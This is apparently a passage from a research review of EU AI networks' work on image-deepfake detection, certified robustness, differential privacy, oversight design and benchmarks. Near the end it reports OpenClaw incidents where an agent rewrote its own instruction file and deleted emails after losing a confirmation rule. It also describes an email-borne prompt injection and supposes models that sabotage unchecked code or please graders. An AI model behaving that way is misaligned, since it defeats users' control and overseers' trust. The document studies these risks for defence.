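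Such research matters for safety because human oversight depends on people noticing mistakes. In an invented example, a system misreads 50 of 1,000 medical scans. A doctor reviews every result but accepts 80% of the wrong ones, out of fatigue or misplaced trust, so 40 errors get through. If a better display or better training cut the doctor's acceptance of wrong results to 40%, only 20 errors would get through. Halving the system's error rate while the doctor still accepted 80% of wrong results would have the same effect.

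Researchers can improve the doctor's side of this by changing what the system shows, how it expresses uncertainty, and when it interrupts the doctor to ask for a decision. Explanations are a popular idea, but a fluent one can make a wrong answer more convincing. Researchers therefore have to measure whether explanations improve people's decisions, not only whether people like them. AI4Europe's description of HumanE-AI-Net sets out the network's aims but gives no such measurements.

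Some research connected with HumaneAI was closer to TAILOR's. Alessandro Daniele and Emile van Krieken took part in a HumaneAI microproject, a small joint project among the network's researchers. Their paper *Refining neural network predictions using background knowledge* (2022) is about correcting a neural network's output with facts that people already know. CASPER is a more recent method with a similar aim.

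Automatic correction also affects the human reviewer. It can remove absurd answers, such as the cat that is not an animal, before anybody sees them. The reviewer then has fewer errors to find, but the remaining ones look plausible and are harder to spot. A reviewer who rarely sees a mistake may also stop looking for one, so a team that adds such a correction should test the person and the system together.

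Research on human-AI teams generally assumes that a person with the right information and enough time could tell a good answer from a bad one. This holds for most medical scans and news photographs, but is much less certain for the output of the most capable general-purpose models, which can write more code than a reviewer could read and prove theorems few people could check. Better displays would help a little with such output, but frontier safety researchers are looking for methods that still work when the overseer is less capable than the system.

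### AI4Media: detecting synthetic images

AI4Media was the network most closely tied to one industry. It divided its research into four areas, as described in CORDIS's *A European Excellence Centre for Media, Society and Democracy*:

- new forms of machine learning, including learning spread over many devices
- robustness, fairness, explainability and privacy
- the analysis and creation of multimedia content
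- AI centred on people and society

Seven use cases connected this research to newsrooms, broadcasters and games companies. One prototype, a mobile app called YDSYO, estimated how sharing the photographs on a person's phone might affect that person's job, loan or housing application. The app did all the analysis on the phone, so no images left the device.

In a white paper on disinformation, AI4Media (2022) reported that the fact-checkers it surveyed had two priorities: detecting synthetic or manipulated media, and detecting disinformation narratives on social networks. More than two thirds said they had a high need for tools with trustworthy-AI features. They considered transparency and explainability the most important of these features.

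The network's best-documented answer to the first need is RINE, a detector for AI-generated images. Koutlis and Papadopoulos (2024), in *Leveraging Representations from Intermediate Encoder-blocks for Synthetic Image Detection*, developed it at the Centre for Research and Technology Hellas, with funding from AI4Media and vera.ai, another EU project. It works as follows:

1. **Input.** The detector takes a square of 224 by 224 pixels from the centre of the image. It does not shrink the whole image to that size, because resizing erases traces that image generators leave behind.
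2. **Features.** It passes the square to CLIP, a large model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP processes an image in 24 successive blocks, each of which produces a summary of 1,024 numbers. The early summaries contain fine visual detail, and the later ones mostly reflect what the picture shows. An earlier detector used only the last summary, but RINE uses all 24.
3. **Weighting.** A small network converts the summaries into features that help to separate real images from fake ones. It learns how much weight each block should have for each feature, and combines everything into one list of numbers.
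4. **Decision.** A classifier turns that list into a probability that the image is fake. If the probability is above 50%, the detector labels the image as fake.

Koutlis and Papadopoulos left CLIP unchanged and trained only the small added networks. They trained the best version on 144,000 images of cars, cats, chairs and horses. All the fakes came from ProGAN, an early image generator. Training took about eight minutes on one graphics card.

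They then tried the detector on 20 test sets, most of them with fakes from other generators. It averaged 91.5% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for the best earlier method. When they used only CLIP's last summary, accuracy fell to 82.5%, which suggests that most of the gain came from the fine detail in the earlier blocks. Images on social media have usually been compressed and cropped. When the researchers randomly applied blurring, cropping, compression and noise, average accuracy was 82.7%.

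These averages include some large failures. Koutlis and Papadopoulos also tested the detector on images from commercial and open diffusion models, a newer type of generator. They trained one version on ProGAN images and another on images from a diffusion model.

| Fakes in the training set | DALL-E 3 | Midjourney | Stable Diffusion 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 21.1% | 34.2% | 66.3% |
| Latent diffusion model | 47.2% | 92.4% | 96.4% |

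If half of the test images were real, the ProGAN version was less than half as accurate on DALL-E 3 as a coin toss. Koutlis and Papadopoulos also measured average precision, which reflects how well the detector ranked fakes above real images. On DALL-E 3 it was 30.7%, about the lowest possible with equal numbers of real and fake images. With that split, the detector would have given almost every real photograph a higher probability of being fake than it gave the DALL-E 3 images, a problem that adjusting the 50% threshold could not fix.

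The problem was milder for Stable Diffusion. The ProGAN version ranked those images well, with an average precision of 91.3%, and a better threshold would have recovered much of the lost accuracy. Training on diffusion images solved the problem for Stable Diffusion and largely solved it for Midjourney, but not for DALL-E 3. Fact-checkers seldom know which generator made a picture, so they cannot tell in advance which of these cases applies.

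### How fact-checkers used the detector

RINE became part of the Fake News Debunker, a browser plugin with more than 130,000 users among journalists and fact-checkers, according to AI4Media (2024). The news agency AFP used the service to debunk false images about the European elections, the war in Ukraine and the Israel-Palestine conflict. The user figure covers the whole plugin, so it does not show how many people used the detector or how often it was right when they did. Deutsche Welle, the German international broadcaster, and the Athens Technology Centre separately tested AI4Media's deepfake and text-verification services in a trial version of Truly Media, a platform for fact-checking teams.

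Even a detector with high average accuracy produces many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 images, 20 of which are fake, and the detector is right 91.5% of the time on both fake and genuine images. It would flag 18 of the fakes and 83 genuine images, so an editor who trusted every warning would reject far more genuine images than fakes.

In the European Commission's *An arms race over disinformation*, Akis Papadopoulos, an AI4Media researcher and one of RINE's two developers, called the technology a "first line of defence" that flags suspicious material for people to examine. *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Verification* (2025), from EDMO, an EU-funded observatory on disinformation, likewise concludes that such methods can help human investigators but cannot replace them.

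The team had to keep retraining its models as new generators appeared. Some of the work continued under vera.ai. By June 2025, Truly Media included services from Papadopoulos's institute that detect synthetic images and deepfake videos (Tsabouraki, 2025, *vera.ai results integrated in Truly Media*).

### What has overtaken RINE

RINE is still competitive on some tests. In *Generalized Synthetic Image Detection with Enhanced RGB-Noise Representation Learning* (2026), it averages 98.6 out of 100 across 16 generators, ahead of seven other detectors, and scores 95 on Midjourney. *Video as Natural Augmentation* (2026) reports that RINE has the best average accuracy on an older collection of fakes, at 91.8%, but only 81.2% on GenImage, a benchmark with eight newer generators. A new detector in the same paper reached 94.7% on GenImage. RINE, which was designed for still images, also did much worse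 on video.

Other researchers have tried to improve detection of images from unseen generators by training on the output of many more generators. A newer detector, CommunityForensics-384, was trained on 2.7 million fakes from 4,803 models. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) reports that this detector scored 0.99 out of 1 on its own evaluation set but 0.87 on a different one. The paper's own CLIP-based detectors scored 0.98 on images like those in their training set but dropped sharply on other families of generators. More varied training data therefore helps a lot, but detection still depends on which generator made the image.

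Large general-purpose vision models may be a better starting point than specialised detectors for detecting AI-generated images. In *Brought a Gun to a Knife Fight* (2025), nearly all specialised detectors failed on images collected from the internet, while most modern vision models did well, probably because these models had seen recent AI-generated images during training. On pictures that no model could have seen, the specialised detectors tended to call everything real, and only one vision model, DINOv3, reliably recognised both real and fake images.

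Test design has changed too. The NTIRE 2026 benchmark combines 42 generators with 36 ways of altering an image, according to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026). The review warns that a detector's average accuracy on familiar generators is a poor guide to its worst-case performance. As in security research, where an attacker looks for the weakest point in a defence, someone who wants to deceive voters can choose whichever generator the detector misses.

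### Large general-purpose models

The networks did little research on large general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, 27 months into the 48-month grants. By then the networks had hired researchers and students for topics they had planned before the pandemic. A doctoral student who had begun a thesis on logical constraints in 2021 could add a chapter on language models, but could not easily start again.

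AI4Media adjusted most visibly to generative AI. Its final report to the Commission lists new techniques for generative AI and large language models among the network's results. DW Innovation, a unit of Deutsche Welle, recalls that the work on disinformation became more prominent and that partners from the entertainment industry began to explore tools that create virtual worlds from written descriptions. For the detection team, the main effect of the new models was a growing number of fakes.

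The European Commission credits the first networks with a better understanding of large language models. It also describes further work on the models' cognitive abilities and mentions a chatbot for migrants. This work suggests a real shift towards language models near the end of the grants, but it concerns what the models can do and how to use them. None of the technical results described above belongs to frontier AI safety.

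RINE uses a large model in another way, taking CLIP as a ready-made component. Koutlis and Papadopoulos needed only good features from CLIP, which an American company had already paid to train, so they did not investigate whether CLIP itself was safe. A European laboratory with a single graphics card could build a useful tool this way, though it had no say in how the underlying model was made.

TAILOR's approach is also used with language models. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) mentions algorithms that guarantee that a model's output follows a given grammar. At each step, the algorithm blocks any next word or symbol that would break the grammar, so a model that writes database queries, for example, can only write well-formed ones. The paper calls the limits of such guarantees and the difficulty of scaling them up a core open challenge.

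Grammar is also the easiest thing to guarantee. A well-formed command can still delete the wrong files. To prevent that, engineers would need rules about the command's effects and a reliable description of the system it runs on. Yang and colleagues could supply both for a grid with a few fires in it, but an AI agent with access to a company's computers has far more possible actions, and nobody has a complete list of the harmful ones.

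## ELSA's research on robustness, privacy and human oversight

ELSA's founders criticised the usual way of defending AI systems, in which engineers fix each attack they find and attackers then study the fix and find a way around it. According to ELLIS Freiburg's *What is ELSA?*, relying on such heuristics alone is "susceptible to arms races" and will not bring reliable or lasting safety. ELSA therefore planned to combine machine learning with methods that carry mathematical guarantees, chiefly robustness certification and differential privacy.

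Suppose a company blurs every image before its software classifies it, because blurring removes the fine noise that attackers add. An attacker who learns of this can design smoother noise that survives the blur. If the company then adds a detector for smooth noise, the attacker can train against the detector. Each fix may pass tests against every known attack, but passing is little evidence that it will stop the next one. A proof of robustness can end the cycle because it covers every attack of a certain kind, including those not yet invented.

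To prove that a defence works, researchers first have to specify the attacks it should withstand. A threat model is a precise statement of what an attacker knows, can do and wants. Someone trying to get past a malware detector might know how the detector works and be able to add any amount of unused code to a program, as long as the program still runs. Someone trying to fool a car's camera might be able to put a sticker on a road sign but have no access to the car's software. A defence proved against one of these attackers may not work against the other. ELSA's *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023) lists threat modelling first among the network's principles, as a practice that AI researchers should adopt from cybersecurity. The agenda also calls for research on trade-offs and impossibilities, so that the field does not make "false promises".

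### Three grand challenges and six use cases

ELSA organised its research around three long-term problems, or grand challenges. They closely follow the three topics in the Commission's 2021 call.

- **Technical robustness and safety:** building systems that withstand attacks and unexpected conditions.
- **Robust private collaborative learning:** letting several organisations train a model together without exposing anyone's data or letting a dishonest participant corrupt the result.
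- **Human agency and oversight:** making models easier to understand and giving people meaningful control over them, within a legal framework.

In the network's original proposal, quoted in Adra's *ELSA*, the first challenge was "Robustness guarantees and certification". The agenda's broader title allows for useful methods that lack a proof. Each challenge began with its own report, and ELSA (2023) names the lead authors. Battista Biggio and three colleagues wrote the report on robustness, and Antti Honkela wrote the one on privacy. The five lead authors on oversight included Plamen Angelov, Umang Bhatt and the legal scholar Karen Yeung.

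ELSA also chose six use cases for testing its methods and runs competitions on them. Each use case is led by one academic and one industrial partner.

| Use case | Academic and industrial leads | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Health | European Molecular Biology Laboratory; NVIDIA | Learning from genomic and clinical data held in different institutions |
| Autonomous driving | Max Planck Society; Valeo | Recognising the surroundings despite extreme weather, accidents or deliberate manipulation |
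| Robotics | KTH in Stockholm; PAL | Learning from human demonstrations while protecting personal data |
| Multimedia | University of Modena and Reggio Emilia; Leonardo | Detecting deepfakes and other manipulated media |
| Cybersecurity | CINI, an Italian computing consortium; Pluribus One | Detecting malware whose makers attack the detector itself |
| Document intelligence | Computer Vision Center in Barcelona; Yooz | Extracting information from documents that contain private details |

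Jahke (2022) reports in *ELSA network celebrates official launch in Barcelona* that the members met in October 2022 to define these cases, which were to be used to measure progress. Three of the six (health, robotics and document intelligence) are mainly about privacy. All six involve systems built for a particular task.

### Certified robustness

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model go wrong. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025) note in *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* that noise too faint for a person to see can change a model's prediction for an image. This is possible because an image contains so many numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000. An attacker can work out whether raising or lowering each one makes the wrong answer more likely. If each change raises the score of the wrong answer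 by only 0.0001, together they raise it by 15.

Randomised smoothing is a way to prove that no such attack exists within a certain distance of an image. The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes a vote. If the original image changes slightly, the noisy copies are distributed almost as before, so the vote cannot change by more than a known amount. A class with a big enough lead therefore still wins.

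Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 how far the image can move before the runner-up might catch up. The formula, as given by Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

- *R* is the certified radius, the distance within which the answer cannot change.
- σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, so a larger σ means noisier copies.
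- *pA* is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that get the winning class.
- *pB* is an upper bound on the share that get the runner-up.
- Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, for example, because 90% of the curve lies below 1.28.

With σ = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

Researchers measure the distance between two images by squaring the change in each colour value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ordinary image file stores colour values in steps of 1/255. A radius of 0.64 then covers an attacker who changes about 27,000 of the 150,000 values by one step each, which nobody would notice. It does not cover a visible sticker. A sticker of 20 by 20 pixels contains 1,200 colour values, and an attacker could change each by less than five steps on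 average while staying within the radius.

More noise does not always help. Suppose an engineer doubles σ to 1 and the classifier's votes on the noisier copies split more evenly, so that *pA* falls to 0.7 and *pB* rises to 0.3. The radius shrinks to 0.52. The certificate applies only to the voting version of the classifier, which has to process each image many times. Because the software estimates the vote shares from a sample, a certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, which the engineer sets in advance.

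### Certifying explanations

With ELSA funding, Anani and colleagues extended this method from predictions to explanations. Many tools explain an image classifier's prediction with a heat map of the pixels that influenced it most. An attacker can change the map almost completely while the prediction stays the same, so a doctor checking why a system detected a tumour might look at the wrong part of the scan.

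Anani and colleagues certify each pixel of the map separately, whereas earlier researchers certified a single number for how similar the whole map would remain. They label a fixed percentage of pixels, those with the highest values, as important and the rest as unimportant, then repeat this on 100 noisy copies of the image. If a pixel gets the same label often enough, the method certifies it, and otherwise it abstains. In most of the experiments, the required probability was 75% and the noise level σ was 0.15, which gives a certified radius of 0.10.

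The team tested 12 explanation methods on five image classifiers, using 100 images. The two best overall were RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the classifier's answer changes, and LRP, which traces the answer back through the network layer by layer. The other methods that work backwards through the network had almost no certifiable pixels when applied to the input image itself.

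Some explanations were stable but useless. When the researchers applied two simple methods to the network's final layer instead, nearly all the pixels passed certification, but the maps showed much the same grid pattern whatever was in the picture. To detect this, the researchers arranged four images in a square and checked whether the certified pixels fell on the right one. The two methods did no better than chance. The researchers also deleted the pixels certified as important, and for RISE and LRP the classifier's confidence dropped steeply after the first deletion. They needed all three tests because ranking the methods by certification alone would have put meaningless maps near the top.

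The certified radius is small. At 0.10, an attacker could change about 650 of an image's 150,000 colour values by one step each. The certificate does not cover larger changes, including many ordinary ones such as turning the camera by a few degrees or driving into fog, which alter most of the image. It also does not show that the classifier's answer is right or that the training data were sound. The researchers chose images that two of the classifiers had recognised with high confidence, so the results may be worse on difficult ones.

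A car company would therefore need to know much more about its perception system than the certified radius. ELSA acknowledges this in its agenda and asks researchers to study a system's design, life cycle and impact as a whole, an approach it calls MLTrustOps.

### Federated learning and differential privacy

Hospitals often cannot share patient records, but a single hospital may have too few patients with a rare disease to train a model well. Federated learning lets hospitals train a model together while each keeps its own records. A central server sends the model to each hospital, which trains it on those records and returns only the changes to the model's parameters. The server averages these changes, updates the model and sends it out again.

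This does not guarantee privacy. Binkyte and colleagues point out that an attacker can reconstruct sensitive information from gradients, the values used to update a model during training. A hospital could also send false updates to corrupt the shared model. The threat model therefore has to specify whether the server and the participants are honest, and who can see the final model.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from the result of a calculation, whatever else they know. Let *D* be a dataset and *D′* the same dataset with one person's record replaced by another. A randomised method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*,

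Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Changing one person's record can raise the probability of any result to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so a result that has a 1% probability with one version of the record can have a probability of at most 2.72% with another if δ is 0, or 2.82% if δ is 0.001.

A low ε also limits an attacker's certainty. Suppose an attacker has narrowed a patient's record down to two equally likely possibilities, healthy or ill. Leaving δ aside, the published result can make the attacker at most 73% sure when ε is 1. When ε is 4, the limit is 98%, which is hardly any protection against this attacker. Both settings count as differential privacy, so readers need the numbers to judge how strong the protection is.

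The noise that provides this protection also makes predictions worse, especially for small datasets. *Noise-Aware Differentially Private Regression via Meta-Learning* (Räisä, Markou and colleagues, 2024), partly funded by ELSA's grant, presents a method for datasets of a few hundred people. An ordinary algorithm may treat noisy data as accurate and become overconfident. The new method learns to recognise privacy noise from simulated data, so it can allow for that noise in real data.

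To predict height from age, for example, the method first limits extreme heights, because no finite amount of noise could hide a person's data if heights had no limit. It then turns the dataset into two smooth curves, one showing how many people are around each age and the other showing the sum of their heights, and adds random noise to both. A neural network uses the noisy curves to predict a height for any age, along with a margin of error. The network never uses the original data, and no further calculation on the noisy curves can weaken the privacy guarantee. Räisä and colleagues also improved the mathematics behind the noise, so they needed about 30% less of it for the same protection.

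They tested the method on a census of 544 !Kung people in southern Africa, using a network trained only on simulated data. With few people in the dataset, the network predicted height and weight much better than a carefully tuned conventional method, and its margins of error were more reliable. With more people, the two methods performed about equally well. Once trained, the network was also several orders of magnitude faster, because it does not have to be retrained for each dataset.

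The result is still a long way from ELSA's health use case. It used one input, age, whereas people's genomes differ at millions of positions, and all the data were in one place. The simulated training data also have to resemble the real data. Another concern is that δ = 0.001 would, in principle, also allow a method that published each person's full record with a probability of one in a thousand, which would expose about one record in every two releases of a dataset this size. The noise used here does not fail in that way, but this cannot be known from the values of ε and δ alone.

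### When a system should abstain or warn

Research on ELSA's third challenge, human oversight, has to account for how people react to AI systems, such as how a loan officer responds to a warning. Mathematics cannot bound these reactions as it can bound the effect of noise on an algorithm, so the research relies more on law, design and studies of human behaviour.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) compares two designs for what a system should do when its prediction is uncertain. In selective abstention, the system hides the prediction and the person decides without it. In selective friction, the person sees the prediction with a yellow flag that warns of the uncertainty. ELSA funded three of the six researchers, including Bhatt.

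In both designs, the system measures uncertainty as entropy. For a yes-or-no prediction, entropy runs from 0, when the model is certain, to 1, when it gives each answer a 50% probability. A probability of 60% gives an entropy of 0.97 and a probability of 70% gives 0.88, so with a threshold of 0.9 the system would intervene in the first case but not the second.

Such a threshold can affect some groups more than others, even though it looks neutral. A lender's model may have less data on applicants from a minority group, so more of its predictions for them will be close to 50%. Under abstention, these applicants would more often go to manual review, wait longer and depend on the judgment of an individual loan officer. Two people who are equally likely to repay could go through different procedures because the model has less data on one applicant's group.

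The study is a legal analysis of two hypothetical cases, consumer credit and predictions of reoffending. For each case, Sargeant and colleagues consider four possibilities, in which the model makes an uncertain prediction, either favourable or unfavourable, and the person accepts or rejects it. They apply UK law, above all the Equality Act 2010, and conclude that both designs risk unlawful indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without good enough reason. They consider friction easier to justify because everybody goes through the same process and the decision-maker keeps the information in the prediction.

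Friction could still make decisions worse. The researchers worry most about a lender or judge who sees that a favourable prediction is uncertain and overrules it out of prejudice. They cite evidence that most human overrides either are no better than random or favour people who are already advantaged. Warnings can also have too little effect. Courts in Wisconsin must attach written warnings to the scores of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, but critics doubt that these make judges more sceptical of a score they have already seen.

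As Sargeant and colleagues say, it is an open question whether yellow flags improve decisions. Answering it would take an experiment with real decision-makers. They recommend training staff, checking that the model's probabilities are accurate for each group, and recording why the person agreed or disagreed with the model. A recent change to UK data protection law makes these records more important. Companies can avoid some of the safeguards on automated decisions if a person is meaningfully involved, which may tempt them to add a reviewer who approves everything.

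### Does the approach work for general-purpose models?

A critic from frontier AI safety could accept all of these results and still say that they miss the main danger. Certified robustness deals with slight alterations to an image, and differential privacy with a change to a single record in a dataset. Both show that a small change has a small effect, but a capable model with the wrong aim would pursue that aim with or without the change. If a model deliberately wrote faulty code whenever the code seemed unlikely to be checked, a certificate of stability would at most confirm that small changes to the input did not alter this behaviour.

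A "small change" is also hard to define in language. Adding the word "not" to an instruction is a tiny edit that should change the answer completely, while rephrasing the whole instruction should leave the answer the same. Researchers can measure the distance between two images with a simple formula, but no such formula captures the difference in meaning between two sentences.

Mario Fritz, ELSA's coordinator, argues for applying the security approach to general-purpose models. In *Fundamental Risks in the Current Deployment of General-Purpose AI Models*, Fritz (2025) argues that these models have come to resemble operating systems, since they control other software and have access to private data, but lack a basic protection of secure software, the separation of data from instructions. A well-designed database stores a name typed into a web form as a name, even if it looks like a command.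 A language model receives data and instructions as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction it was only supposed to read.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in material the model will read. For example, an attacker might want a confidential file from a manager whose AI assistant summarises incoming email. The attacker has no access to the manager's computer but knows roughly how such assistants work, and sends the manager an email with a hidden sentence telling the assistant to forward the file. This description of the attacker's goal, knowledge and access is a complete threat model, and it suggests specific safeguards, such as requiring the manager's approval before the assistant sends anything. Fritz and colleagues described and demonstrated these attacks in 2023, before companies had widely deployed such assistants. The US standards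 agency NIST has since included them in its classification of threats.

ELSA's founding argument was that safety claims need a stated threat model and proof. The first requirement applies well to general-purpose models when the danger is an outside attacker, but proof is harder to provide. Fritz and colleagues formally defined the separation of data and instructions and built a test for it, but the language models of the time did badly, and Fritz writes that it is unclear how to impose the separation. His two examples of successful guarantees are differential privacy and robustness certification, the methods ELSA started with. For general-purpose models he recommends automated red teaming, in which software searches for attacks and learns from earlier ones. This may find problems sooner, but it is still part of the arms race that ELSA hoped to escape.

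A company can use differential privacy when adapting a language model to confidential documents, and the privacy guarantee then covers those documents. It does not cover the huge public datasets used in the first stage of training. Räisä and colleagues note that these datasets probably come from the internet and may contain sensitive material themselves.

Much of ELSA's other work on language models also concerns security and privacy. Fritz reports that AI agents negotiating with each other are vulnerable to a hostile participant, and that he and colleagues built a test to find security holes in code written by language models. ELLIS Freiburg describes ELSA's own case study on language models as covering personal data in training sets, compliance with data protection law, and whether people can understand and evaluate the models' output. These problems matter to anyone who uses a chatbot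 at work, and they can all arise without the model having an aim of its own.

### Causality and trade-offs

Other ELSA research examines what models learn to rely on. In a 2025 paper, Binkyte and colleagues argue that many conflicts between the goals of trustworthy AI arise because models learn correlations instead of causes. For instance, a language model might associate "doctor" with "male" because the two words often appear together. Removing every trace of gender could make the model less accurate where gender matters, as in assessing the risk of some diseases. A model that represented causes could drop the stereotype and keep the medical information. Angelov's slides about the network, *ELSA*, list the paper among ELSA's main cross-topic contributions.

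The successor paper, *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026), defines each goal as a requirement that a model's behaviour stay the same when something else changes. Fairness requires this when a person's age or sex changes, privacy when one person's data is removed from the training set, and robustness when the model moves to a new setting. A model trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that improves it, including patterns that violate these requirements.

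They illustrated this with artificial data on whether patients return to hospital within 30 days. In the data, age affects a patient's risk through laboratory results, which doctors may legitimately use. Age also influences the type of insurance, which the researchers treat as an unfair stand-in for age. Each hospital also has quirks in how it records data, which help with prediction there but would cause errors elsewhere.

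Adding privacy noise to every feature reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still work out a patient's insurance from the other data. A general fairness rule suppressed both the useful and the unfair effects of age. A model given a diagram of causes and effects did best on fairness, privacy and explainability. A version with only partial causal knowledge, trained on data from several hospitals, came second on these goals and did better in a hospital it had never seen.

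This is a clear illustration but weak evidence, as Binkyte and colleagues partly acknowledge. They generated the data from a single causal diagram, chosen to make the conflicts visible, and gave the best model that diagram. Nobody has such a diagram for everything a language model has learned. The researchers accept that specifying causes throughout a large model is impractical, partly because one internal component can represent several concepts. They suggest more varied training data, extra training after the main stage and direct experiments on the model's internal parts, but they tested none of these on a language model.

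Causal methods could also help with models that learn the wrong aims. A model that has learned to please its graders instead of to do the task well has also picked up a pattern that held in training and may fail elsewhere. Showing that causal methods can detect or prevent this would be a substantial result for frontier safety, but the hospital simulation does not test whether they can.

### Systems that change after testing

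Fritz's group at CISPA has addressed loss of control in a position paper, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2025, later updated for a 2026 conference). Sheth, Wehner and colleagues discuss agents that keep producing new ideas or behaviour without a fixed goal. They mainly argue that a safety certificate for such an agent can expire. An evaluator may correctly judge the agent's present behaviour acceptable, but the agent keeps learning and may later behave harmfully in ways the evaluator could not predict.

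This is a problem for ELSA's preferred kind of proof. A certified radius applies only to one particular model and must be recalculated if the model's weights change. Sheth and colleagues call for constraints and oversight that adapt over time, and they formally define when a certificate has failed. Their definition does not show how to prevent the failure, and it depends on an estimate of future harm, which is much harder to obtain than the number of noisy images a classifier labels correctly.

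Two incidents with OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, show how such failures can begin. In one, the agent changed the file containing its own behavioural instructions, and the user noticed the effects only two weeks later. In the other, a user had told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting on an email inbox. When the agent's working memory filled up, its software shortened the conversation record and the instruction was lost. The agent then began deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. Nobody had attacked the agent, so a threat model limited to an outside attacker's knowledge, capabilities and goals would not have covered this case.

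## ELSA's benchmarks and competitions

Researchers who test their own defence also choose the attacks, and they may choose ones that the defence handles well. In a shared benchmark, everyone works with the same data and the organisers decide what the attacker can do. The Commission had broader reasons for requiring benchmarks in the 2021 call that ELSA won. According to CORDIS, the Commission wanted networks to test their methods on data from real applications, so that basic research would also address industrial and social problems. It also expected public comparisons to motivate the network, help researchers publish, and show companies what the technology could do.

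The Commission also wanted these tests built into the AI-on-demand platform. ELSA launched its own website, the ELSA Benchmarks Platform, in 2023. Members use it to share data and run competitions on the network's six use cases (Theobald, 2024, *Successful year for ELSA network*).

### From a use case to a ranked table

A use case such as "tackling disinformation" is too broad to score, so the organisers first have to narrow it down. *Distinguishing Multimodal DeepFakes from Natural Images* (Baraldi, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2023) describes a plan to do this for deepfakes. The plan has two tasks: recognising images that a computer generated entirely, and finding the altered part of a real photograph. It required a large set of real and fake images, a list of image generators that a deceiver might use, and a metric for each task. The main metric was accuracy for whole images and, for altered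 photographs, the overlap between the area a detector marks and the area actually changed.

An entrant runs the detector on the test images and uploads its predictions as a file. The platform calculates the score and adds the entry to a ranked table, with a separate table for each generator and each release of the data. The organisers planned to limit the number of uploads where possible, because an entrant who can try hundreds of slightly different versions may find one that scores well on the test images by luck.

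Entrants could also submit their code. The platform would then rerun their detectors whenever the organisers added images from a new generator, and everybody could see how well each detector handled them. This would have been useful for a detector like AI4Media's RINE, which did well on many generators but failed on DALL-E 3.

| Use case | Task | Data | Threat or difficulty | What decides the ranking |
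|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document intelligence | Answer questions about invoices | 336,842 questions on 37,669 documents | Somebody extracts a supplier's details from the model | Data exchanged in training, or quality of answers under a privacy limit |
| Cybersecurity | Recognise malicious Android apps | 75,000 apps for training, 6,250 for the main test | A malware author disguises an app | Share of disguised malware detected |
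| Autonomous driving | Label every pixel of a street scene | Six sets of test images | Bad weather, glare and unfamiliar objects | A combined index of nine measures |
| Multimedia | Recognise generated images | 11.5 million images | New image generators | Accuracy |

### Answering questions about private invoices

ELSA's document competition took place at NeurIPS 2023, a machine-learning conference. Tobaben, Souibgui and colleagues (2024), in *NeurIPS 2023 Competition*, describe a scenario in which several companies want to train one model to read invoices but cannot show each other the documents. The organisers divided real invoices from thousands of suppliers among ten simulated companies. Each entrant used federated learning to train the same starting model, which had about 250 million parameters.

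The organisers scored answers from 0 to 1 and gave partial credit to those that were nearly correct. If the correct total is "1250.00" and the model outputs "1260.00", one of the seven characters is wrong and the answer scores 0.86.

In the first track, entrants had to reduce how much data the companies and the central server exchanged during training, while keeping the average score above 0.824, which was 5% below the organisers' baseline on the validation data. The baseline exchanged 44.65 gigabytes. A team from Carnegie Mellon University in the United States won with 0.38 gigabytes, a reduction of more than 99%.

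The team froze most of the model and trained a small set of added parameters, a technique called LoRA, along with a few of the original ones. This cut each message from about 1.1 gigabytes to 13.7 megabytes. In each of seven rounds, two companies each received one message and sent one back, so the total was 13.7 × 2 × 7 × 2, or 384 megabytes. The team later cut the total to 7.7 megabytes by training longer between rounds and compressing the messages.

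The same team found that a model trained on one company's invoices alone could also pass the required score, so such a company would not have needed to train with others. The track was a good test of communication efficiency, but the organisers had set the required score too low to show that federated learning was worthwhile.

In the second track, entrants had to protect each supplier with differential privacy and get the best score they could at three privacy levels. These levels were set by the parameter ε, with a lower ε meaning stronger protection.

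| Entry | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashoka University, India (winner) | 0.585 | 0.612 | 0.623 |
| NTT, Japan (second place) | 0.572 | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.483 | 0.502 | 0.513 |

The winners improved on the baseline by 10 to 11 points, again with LoRA, which trains fewer parameters and so required less added noise overall. However, the best score without privacy protection was 0.889, so the model still lost much of its accuracy.

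Nearly all of that loss had already occurred at ε = 8, where the formal guarantee is very weak. Ignoring δ, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a supplier's invoices were in the training data could in principle become 99.97% sure at ε = 8, compared with 73% at ε = 1. The winning score was only 0.04 lower at ε = 1 than at ε = 8, so a company willing to accept the drop to 0.62 would lose little more by choosing the much stronger protection.

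The platform could score answers automatically but could not check privacy. Entrants had to submit a mathematical proof and their source code, and several organisers reviewed these by hand, since a small programming error can invalidate the privacy guarantee. Tobaben and colleagues warn that manual review would not work with many more entrants. They did not attack the trained models to see what leaked, and left that for a later competition.

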